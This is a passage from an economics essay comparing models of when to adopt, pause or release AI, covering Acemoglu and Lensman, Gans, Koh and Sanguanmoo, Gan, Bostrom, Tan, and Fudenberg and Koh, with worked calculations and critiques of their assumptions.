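Choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability, is a much cruder rule. Suppose the test misses one harmful model in 100. Hosting first could then end at −25 if the developer published a model the test had missed, so under this rule the developer should never publish. The same would be true if the test missed one in a million. The rule therefore gives nobody a reason to improve the test, which is a serious defect when better tests are the main benefit of waiting. It makes more sense when the worst outcome is extinction, because a small chance of that can outweigh everything else, but even then a regulator has to be able to ignore wildly improbable scenarios.

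People who dislike ambiguity will often choose more caution than the average estimate supports. An article on VoxEU explains that they give more weight to the climate models that predict greater damage, and cutting emissions brings the largest benefit in those models. The article reaches this simple result by leaving out uncertainty about the cost of the cuts, which it describes as much smaller than uncertainty about the damage. That may be reasonable for the climate. But the benefits lost by restricting AI are also very uncertain, so someone who dislikes ambiguity might worry about those losses too, which weakens the argument for caution.

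Rules of this kind can also cause problems when decisions come in sequence, as Lange and Treich discuss. The least favourable estimate for a whole plan need not be the least favourable at each stage, so a regulator might plan to approve a model if it passes its tests, see it pass, and then refuse approval. Developers would have less reason to pay for tests if they expected this. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the standard before the tests begin and keeping to it, unless the results reveal a danger that nobody had considered.

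## Economic models of AI adoption with and without a way back

Recent economic models of AI adoption lead to conflicting advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a regulator can learn about a technology's dangers while she waits. Some economists assume learning by waiting, in which time and testing reveal the dangers without wide use. Others assume learning by doing, in which the dangers show up only once many people use the technology.

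### Adopting as the years pass without a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one such as AI. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, every sector that has switched tries to go back, and each fails with probability η. A sector that fails suffers the damage permanently. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove language models from teaching even after learning that the models harm pupils.

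Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. The best plan is therefore to adopt AI gradually, starting in sectors where a disaster would do little damage and moving to more dangerous ones as confidence grows.

A sector should switch once its gain this year is larger than its expected loss from getting stuck. If AI suits every sector equally well, and all amounts are shares of what the sector would produce with AI, the condition is

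1 − R > μλη × [R/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)/(ρ − g_N)]

- R is what the old technology would produce.
- D is the yearly damage after a disaster.
- μ (mu) is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming at all.
- λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming.
- ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies.

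The first term in the brackets is the present value of the output a stuck sector could have had by going back. The second is the present value of the damage, after subtracting what AI still produces. Solving for D gives the adoption threshold

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − g_O)]

and a sector should switch when its D is below L.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They set η at 0.5, the discount rate at 4% and the old technology's growth at 2%, and spread damages evenly between one and five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally productive. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their 2023 working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, had the same inputs and results. Putting these inputs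 into the formula confirms the results, with full adoption in year 43 and year 59.

### What a way back is worth

At 2.6% growth, the old technology produces 0.887 times as much as the new one by year 20. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming has dropped from 20% to 8.4%, because 20 years without a disaster are more likely if none is coming. The table gives the threshold for that year, first with η at 0.5 and then with only a 10% chance that a sector would get stuck.

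| Year 20, growth of 2.6% | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| μλη | 0.0021 | 0.00042 |
| (1 − R)/(μλη) | 53.7 | 268.5 |
| R/(ρ − g_O) | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Threshold L | 1.13 | 4.14 |
| Share of sectors that should have switched | 3.3% | 78% |
| Year the first sector should switch | 18 | 6 |
| Year the last sector should switch | 43 | 22 |

The danger is the same in both columns, but full adoption comes about two decades earlier in the one where sectors can go back more often. Someone who wants AI to spread quickly therefore has a reason to spend money on keeping old systems and trained staff available. In a sector where a disaster would do damage equal to twice its output, the gain from AI in year 20 would be 11.3% of the sector's output with AI. The expected loss from getting stuck would be 24.4% of that output if η is 0.5 and 4.9% if η is 0.1. Lowering η from 0.5 to 0.1 would make adoption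 worthwhile, and the sector could spend up to about 6% of its output that year on its fallback and still come out ahead.

This result depends on a generous assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that a sector suffers no damage at all if it switches back. In practice, a school that stopped using a harmful chatbot would still have pupils who had missed a year of learning, and a hospital would still have patients who had died. So η measures how hard it is to stop using a technology, but not whether people can repair the harm it has already done.

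Firms would adopt AI faster than this plan recommends if they bore only part of the damage. For example, each firm might count only the square root of the damage, so that a firm whose sector would suffer damage of four times its output would count only twice its output. Full adoption at 2.6% growth would then come around year 30 instead of year 43. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using AI could correct this, and that the right tax is proportional to η. For the firm in this example, the tax in year 20 would be about 30% of output if η were 0.5 and 6% if η were 0.1.

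In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities. At 3.8% growth, damage grows almost as fast as the discount rate shrinks it, so a permanent loss is worth 500 times one year's loss, compared with 71 times at 2.6% growth. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) has a version with fixed damages. Solving its equation puts full adoption at about year 21 for the slower technology and year 10 for the faster one, so faster growth brings adoption forward. Acemoglu and Lensman find growing damage more natural for AI. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less obviously so for job losses, which stop growing once the jobs are gone.

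The weakest assumption is that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and argued that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. They also acknowledged that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the danger. If nobody learned anything without using AI, the estimated chance of a disaster would stay at 20% until adoption began, and a planner who kept to the same rule would not let the first sector switch until year 37.

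### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reversed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share *x* of the economy that adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the harm becomes visible before the second period with probability *x*, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts.

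Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 15% chance that AI is harmful and also causes damage of 5. Period two counts for 0.9 as much as period one. If adoption in period one is a fraction *x* of full adoption, its expected net benefit in that period is *x* × (1 − 0.15 × 5), or 0.25*x*.

In period two the planner extends AI to the whole economy unless harm has appeared. There is an 85% chance that AI is harmless, which brings 1. There is a 0.15 × (1 − *x*) chance that it is harmful but nobody has noticed, which brings 1 − 5 = −4. If the harm has appeared and adoption is reversible, the planner withdraws AI and gets nothing. The total is

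0.25*x* + 0.9 × [0.85 − 0.6 × (1 − *x*)] = 0.225 + 0.79*x*

This always rises with *x*, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere at once, for a value of 1.015.

If adoption is irreversible, the share *x* has to keep using AI even after the harm appears, at a loss of 4 per unit. That subtracts 0.9 × 0.15*x* × 4*x*, and the total becomes

0.225 + 0.79*x* − 0.54*x*²

This is highest when *x* is 0.79/1.08, or about 73%, where it is worth 0.514. Adopting everywhere would be worth 0.475. (The formula for the best share printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript would recommend full adoption here, but it doesn't follow from the manuscript's own expression for the total value.)

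The next table gives the best share to adopt in period one for several chances of harm, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance of harm | If nobody can learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 21% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reversibility matters most in the middle rows. At a 25% chance of harm, the expected damage from AI is 1.25, which exceeds the benefit of 1. A planner who can withdraw AI should still try it everywhere, because learning whether it is harmful is worth more than the expected loss in period one, while a planner who can't withdraw it should not start. At 21%, even a planner who can't withdraw AI should try it in part of the economy to learn whether it is harmful.

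Preparing for harm can replace some of this caution. In the 15% case, full irreversible adoption becomes the best choice if preparation cuts the possible damage from 5 to just under 4. Gans suggests, for example, spending on cybersecurity and on tools that counter misinformation.

Gans's weakest assumption is that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to adoption, so that the last firm's adoption reveals as much as the first's. A limited trial often reveals most of what wide use would. If a product injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 300,000 users has about a 95% chance of producing at least one injury, although someone still has to trace its cause. Suppose adoption by a tenth of the economy had an 86% chance of exposing the harm, and that the chance approached certainty beyond that (1 − e^(−20*x*), where *x* is the share of the economy that has adopted). In the irreversible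 15% case, the best first step would then be 17% of the economy instead of 73%. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

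The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because some harms take longer to appear than anyone is prepared to monitor for them. In the 25% row, trying AI everywhere is worthwhile only if a full period of use has at least a 53% chance of revealing the harm.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

People usually learn in both ways, and a regulator rarely knows as much as the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm learns more as the scale increases and as time passes, and the two can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for years. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. It tends to take too much risk because it captures a large part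 of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale the technology that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. At each point, she sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, using only what she knows. The cap rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news, but it never falls, because scaling back is impossible.

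In Gans's irreversible 15% example, the cap on adoption would be 73% in period one. It would then rise to 100% if no harm appeared and stay at 73% if harm did. Without the cap, a firm that counted only half of society's net loss would adopt AI everywhere at once, which is worth 0.475 to society, compared with 0.514 under the cap.

They prove that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Within the model's assumptions, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology herself, whatever the firm has learned and however much risk it likes. The firm might stay below the cap, but this does society no harm, because a firm that likes risk holds back only when its information is discouraging enough to justify caution for everyone. The firm must also be free to go up to the cap without a net penalty, since a penalty could deter a firm with good private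 information.

The second result is that, if the possible levels of technology are finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. It therefore avoids the problem of a regulator who plans to approve a model if it passes its tests, then refuses after it passes.

The guarantee holds however little the regulator knows about the firm, but it can fail if she misjudges the danger. In Gans's example, the right cap is 73% if the chance of harm is 15%, but there should be no cap at 10% and no irreversible adoption at 25%. This sensitivity is the most serious weakness of the approach, because regulators have little data to estimate that chance. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments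 looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### When learning first is not best

The speed limit also works when delay gives people time to make a technology safer as well as to learn whether it is dangerous. That changes the question of when to pause. A developer might do so at once, or first build a somewhat stronger model and study that.

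The economist Li Gan compares these choices in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The risk is an irreversible loss of human control. Part of that risk comes from running the current model and grows with every month it operates. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model and depends on how far the laboratory advances, not how fast. Safety research reduces both parts, and what researchers learn from one model also makes later ones safer.

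A month's pause is worth taking if

*m* × A > *w*

where *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is all the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. An early pause has two advantages, since nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe. If safety research achieved nothing, *m* would be zero and a pause would only add exposure.

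In Gan's main scenario, rapid progress lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. A 12-month pause moves the computers used for building stronger models to safety research. Gan then varies whether the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and whether researchers' earlier knowledge still applies to stronger models.

| Safety research on stronger models | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Chance of catastrophe if the pause begins at once | Chance if it begins in the best month |
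|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where research improves and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even there, pausing at once is only three percentage points worse. Wrongly assuming that knowledge carries over is a worse mistake, because it doubles the remaining risk. A developer could partly check this assumption by trying safety methods from an older model on a newer one.

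A limit on monthly danger can make the best date for a pause even later. With the technology in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 a month (roughly a 14% chance of catastrophe), a pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 to keep the danger under the ceiling. An earlier pause produces too little lasting protection for the final models, and a later one begins after the laboratory has already exceeded the ceiling. The best pause in that window leaves a 32% chance of catastrophe overall, compared with 27% for the best pause without the ceiling.

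### Matching the learning to the harm

Publishing model weights is irreversible, but a developer can learn by doing before it publishes. Hosted access and trials with testers under contract give it much of the learning that Gans values while delaying publication. It can also learn some of what strangers do with unmonitored copies by studying similar weights that others have already published.

Hazardous knowledge calls for learning by waiting, because releasing it to see what happens is itself the harm. Closed trials can measure how much a system helps without giving the public anything new, as when Hong and colleagues gave novices unfiltered models in a supervised laboratory. Software flaws are an exception when owners can install repairs quickly. Neither waiting nor releasing protects encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

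Learning by doing works for ordinary deaths when harm appears quickly and investigators can trace its cause. Drug regulators rely on this when they start with small trials and then expand them. When the cause is hard to trace, or the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, wide use harms people long before anyone recognizes the danger. To prevent extinction, people have to learn beforehand from tests and weaker systems, so Gan's question about whether the knowledge carries over becomes crucial.

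Entrenched control is the hardest case, because short tests can't reveal it and a country that tries AI everywhere may lose the ability to go back. The best source of evidence is probably partial adoption, such as automating two of 20 tax offices and keeping enough trained staff in the others to restore those two. A speed limit on adoption suits this case because the danger depends on total adoption. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator who can always enforce the limit, and whoever is entrenching power would have good reason to weaken that regulator first.

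Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without real use. It also says that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause, which leaves out pauses that give defenders time to prepare.

### Why the calibrations are not forecasts

Acemoglu and Lensman calculated what a planner should do under their assumptions and did not try to predict what firms will do. In their example, no sector adopts the new technology for about 18 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, or for about nine years if it grows by 3.8%. By contrast, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, as Gans notes.

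Their inputs are also mostly guesses. They took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI researchers, about 10%, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. Their growth rates come from a consultancy's forecast of how much AI and other automation might add to American growth. They give no measurement to support the 50% chance of getting stuck, and they call for careful research into all these values. Gan also describes his magnitudes as judgments, most of which he took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

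Small changes to such inputs can reverse a model's main result. If Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate were 5% instead of 4%, and nothing else changed, the faster-growing technology would be fully adopted around year 32 and the slower one around year 36. In their main example, the slower one is fully adopted first.

The direction of η's effect is much more robust. In their formula, once AI produces more than the old technology, a lower chance of getting stuck raises the adoption threshold for any discount rate, growth rate or estimate of the danger that the model allows. The size of the increase depends on all three.

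## The irreversible costs of waiting

In the model example, a developer who hosts first gives up some benefit in one period but can still have everything else later. Real delays can do more harm than that, because people can't recover some of what they lose while they wait.

### Permanent damage and unrecoverable spending

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000) that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. The damage from a pollutant may be permanent, and money spent on reducing it usually can't be recovered. For example, a power station can't return its filters if scientists later find that the pollutant was harmless. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason both to limit the pollutant early and to delay the spending.

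In the models Pindyck solved, greater uncertainty always favoured delaying the policy. In one example, a $4 billion policy would end all emissions of a pollutant that never decays. If the future amount of pollutant were certain, the government should act immediately. With some random variation in the amount, it should wait until 6.7 million tons had accumulated, and with four times as much variation, until 16.2 million. Adopting the policy commits the government to its whole cost, while delaying it for a month adds only a month of emissions.

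This result assumes that nobody can reverse the policy or recover any of its cost, which Pindyck admitted "may be extreme". Governments can often avoid the problem by acting temporarily. Pindyck reports that the economist Charles Kolstad found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones in a model with learning. According to *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014), a regulator facing both irreversibilities has to watch two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

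A three-month delay before a developer publishes a model is like a temporary emission cut. A law that creates a licensing agency is more like the filters, because companies hire staff to comply with it and design products around it, and those who benefit from the rules then defend them. In the model example, suppose a temporary restriction has probability *q* of becoming permanent, which would force the developer to host in both periods. Hosting first is then worth 14.5 − 4.5*q*, and publishing now is better if *q* is above about 56%.

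### Cures, investment and skills

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI will eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, and a restriction postpones this by a year, about 620,000 people will die who would otherwise have lived longer. Their deaths are as irreversible as any a harmful model causes, and they are easier to overlook because nobody can name the victims.

These deaths count against a restriction only if it delays the cures. A ban on training stronger models might delay them a great deal. Keeping a model's weights private for six months would probably delay them much less, since medical researchers could still use the hosted version. Laboratory work and clinical trials also take years, however good the model is.

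Lost investment can usually be made up. A company that postpones building a data centre can build it later, and loses only its use in the meantime. Skills can be harder to recover, because a student who leaves a field for lack of work may never return. In the model example, the developer should still wait unless the delay permanently destroys more than about 26% of what period two would have been worth. A year's delay would rarely destroy that much of a whole industry's value, though it could do so for a small company that runs out of money.

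### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Waiting is also dangerous, because everyone now alive will die within some decades without a great advance in medicine.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they will live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

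(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below 33%.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. Its figures come from the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum.

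| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes about two percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch and gone on to a very long life. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only eight months.

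His assumptions imply a general rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + *k*)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch once the risk is down to 18.6%.

In one of Bostrom's many variations, valuing each later year of life 3% less than the one before lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, but the delay disappears if life after the launch is also twice as good. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the real thing. He therefore advises developing quickly and pausing briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's model, a late pause was better only when research improved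 greatly with stronger models and much of the earlier knowledge stopped applying, so the two mostly disagree about how useful early safety research is.

### Objections to Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. If everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 205 million people would die annually, but the true figure is 62 million, or about 0.76% of the world's population. Most people are young enough that their risk of dying will stay low for some years before it rises. If between 0.8% and 1% of people now alive die each year over the next decade, the same rule extends the eight-month delay to between about 9 and 11 years. The 97% threshold does not change, because it depends only on life expectancy.

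The best launch date also differs greatly from person to person, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By his rule, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch in about four months, and someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years. A launch date averaged over everyone would suit neither of them.

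The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes, and thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk, but he doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. The consent objection does not depend on the model's numbers, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even if the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

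A commenter on the forum objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a successful launch had only a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise changed nothing. Average life expectancy after a success would be 53.6 years, so by that reasoning people should accept a 25% risk of dying at once. Few would, which suggests that people value the thousandth year of life less than the next one. Bostrom tested a moderate version of that preference, and it lengthened the delays only slightly.

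He wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It does establish that delay loses lives, which a case for waiting has to take into account, but not how large that loss is, because nobody knows whether superintelligence would deliver anything like 1,400 years, or how soon.

### When a rival can publish instead

Keeping a model's weights private preserves a choice only while nobody else can make that choice. Suppose the rival in the earlier example, instead of being certain to publish equivalent weights before period two, does so with probability *r*. If it does, period two is worth 6 whatever the developer did. Otherwise the developer uses its test results and period two is worth 9.5. Hosting first is then worth

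5 + 9.5 × (1 − *r*) + 6*r* = 14.5 − 3.5*r*

Publishing now is worth 12, so hosting first is better while *r* is below about 0.71. The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the model is likely to be.

| Chance the model is harmful | Publish now | Host first, no rival | Host first, rival certain to publish | Host first if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 14.75 | 13 | Never |
| 8% | 13.6 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 36% |
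| 10% | 12 | 14.5 | 11 | 71% |
| 12% | 10.4 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 95% |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 7 | Any value |

In the last row, publishing does more harm than good on average, so the developer should not publish first even if a rival is sure to publish later. Waiting at least prevents a period of harm. Longer use raises the threshold for *r*. If a one-year test comes before five years of use and the chance of harm is 10%, hosting first is better unless *r* is above 94%. A weaker test lowers the threshold, from 71% to 43% if it catches only half of harmful models.

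A developer who argues that someone else will do it is therefore making a claim about *r*, and should estimate *r*. If five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 67%. With six rivals it is 74%, just above the threshold. But their choices are rarely independent. If every developer publishes because the others probably will, their shared expectation causes the publication. The developer most likely to publish is the one who most underestimates the danger, a problem that Bostrom and two co-authors named the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

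The speed of rivals matters as well as their intentions. A leading developer can use its lead to test a model and lose little until a competitor catches up. AISI estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, which gives a rough idea of how long that could be. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks has much less time to test.

### Tan's model of a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Firms often wait to invest because they would lose money if the investment failed, and they can let a rival take the risk instead. Tan argues that this reason for waiting disappears when failure would ruin everyone, because staying out of the race does not protect a country if its rival's AGI causes a global disaster.

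Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss each country suffers in a disaster, and π (the Greek letter pi) the chance that the AGI is safe. S is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from disaster, D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Going first is better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

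The next table uses invented numbers, with an 80% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 10 and nothing for second place.

| Lowest value of AGI at which | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploying brings the leader a net gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Deploying brings the two countries together a net gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If AGI is worth 30 and D is 100, the leader loses 6 on average and the follower loses 20. Each country would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the values at which a country prefers leading to following but expects a net loss from deploying the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region but doesn't make racing more attractive.

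A larger D does make racing more attractive to a country that thinks its own AGI is safer. Suppose it believes it has an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival only 75%. With D at 100, it should go first whenever AGI is worth more than 6.25, half the earlier threshold. With D at 200, it should go first to stop the rival, even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". The reasoning is sound if the country is right about its safety and the rival would deploy, but when both countries believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong.

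The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the first country holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nobody gains or loses. With no prize for second place, deploying is then better only when

πV − I > (1 − *r*)(1 − π)D

If AGI is worth 30 and the danger, D, is 100, a country should deploy only if *r*, the probability that its rival goes ahead, is above 30%. If D is 200, *r* must be above 65%. A greater danger therefore does deter a country that thinks its rival might hold back, and the size of D stops mattering only when *r* is exactly 1. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, which may be true now but is the point in dispute.

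Tan predicts that even a serious accident short of global ruin would not slow the race, because it would change only beliefs about D. But an accident that frightened both countries could also reduce *r*. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best length of delay to later work. The model explains why competition reduces the value of waiting, but not by how much.

### Liability, shared prizes and mutual restraint

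The first of Tan's two remedies is to make a country or company put up money before deploying AGI, and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification. In the formula, a penalty of twice D raises the leader's threshold to the level that is best for both countries. With D at 100, a penalty of 200 raises it from 12.5 to 62.5.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the method works best for accidents that people survive, and that smaller sums would still help. Under the formula, the penalty also applies only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposed rule it applies to any lack of certification, regardless of the outcome. Most importantly, the remedy needs an authority that can take money from either competitor. A government can do this to companies under its laws, but no such authority exists above the United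 States and China.

The second remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. With D at 100, giving second place 40% also raises the threshold to 62.5, and an equal split removes any reason to go first. This assumes that the winner will keep its promise, but the winner Tan describes has overwhelming economic and military power and could break it without much fear of punishment. The promise is more believable if the countries build the system together, or if the winner's advantage is smaller than Tan supposes.

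*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Sharing the prize weakens the contest, and liability makes a developer bear more of the danger to others, but neither does much to reduce impatience.

Some developers say they would stop if their rivals did. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each can stop permanently and keep earning from what it has already built, but further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

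When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both will do so by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and faster monitoring can make an early stop harder, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

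Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result than Tan largely because, in their model, a firm that stops still has a profitable business. It therefore matters whether the loser of a real race would keep anything worth having, which probably differs between two companies selling chatbots and two countries seeking military dominance.

### Restrictions that concentrate power

Davidson and colleagues warned that a group with much stronger AI than everyone else could seize power. Restricting open weights might help create such a group. If the strongest models were available only through hosted access, a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, would decide who could use them. They could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party as quickly as Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. They would also have the money and influence to keep the restriction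 in place, which could lead to lock-in.

Bostrom lists related dangers among the ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military work, moving AI development to places with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a system of surveillance and control that outlasted its purpose. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

Open weights are only a partial defence against such a group. A government with a million chips can run far more copies of a published model than its opponents can, and may have a better private one. Publication would also help a would-be dictator, because no provider could refuse them access to the model. Competition among several providers, courts that protect customers' access, and outside inspection of the strongest models could limit the concentration of power without making the weights public.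 However, a government that had captured the courts could remove most of these protections.

Keeping one model's weights private for three months barely shifts the balance of power, but a permanent ban on publishing any capable model, enforced by officials inspecting computers, could shift it a great deal. In the model example, hosting first gains 2.5, and an additional one-in-1,000 chance of a permanent loss worth 2,500 would cancel that gain. A tiny chance of an enormous loss can therefore dominate the calculation on either side. Someone who opposes a restriction because it might cause lock-in should estimate how much it changes the chance of lock-in, and someone who supports it because publication might cause a catastrophe should estimate how much it changes the chance of that catastrophe.

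### When the possible loss is extinction

When a harm is bounded, people can compare the expected deaths from acting early with those from waiting. If releasing a medical system early has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. Delaying the release to remove this risk would be a mistake if 2,000 people died because of the delay.

Extinction would kill the people a faster launch was supposed to save. Even if superintelligence would end all death, launching it a year later would mean at most 62 million deaths that an earlier launch could have prevented, or 0.76% of the people alive. If we count only living people and weigh every death equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of about one in 13,000 is enough. These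 are modest requirements when the danger is large and safety research is making progress, but a delay that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worthwhile.

The balance shifts further if future generations count, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would mostly postpone them. Suppose again that the AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and that all that matters is the chance that humanity survives. The best delay then depends on other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which we assume a successful launch would end. If they carry a yearly extinction risk of one in 1,000, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%. If their yearly risk is one in 100, the best delay is about eight years.

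Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made a similar comparison and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Some people also doubt that counting future generations justifies caution. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that the case for delay needs moral premises beyond maximising total welfare. One such premise, which not everyone accepts, is that a future full of AI minds would be much less valuable than a human one.

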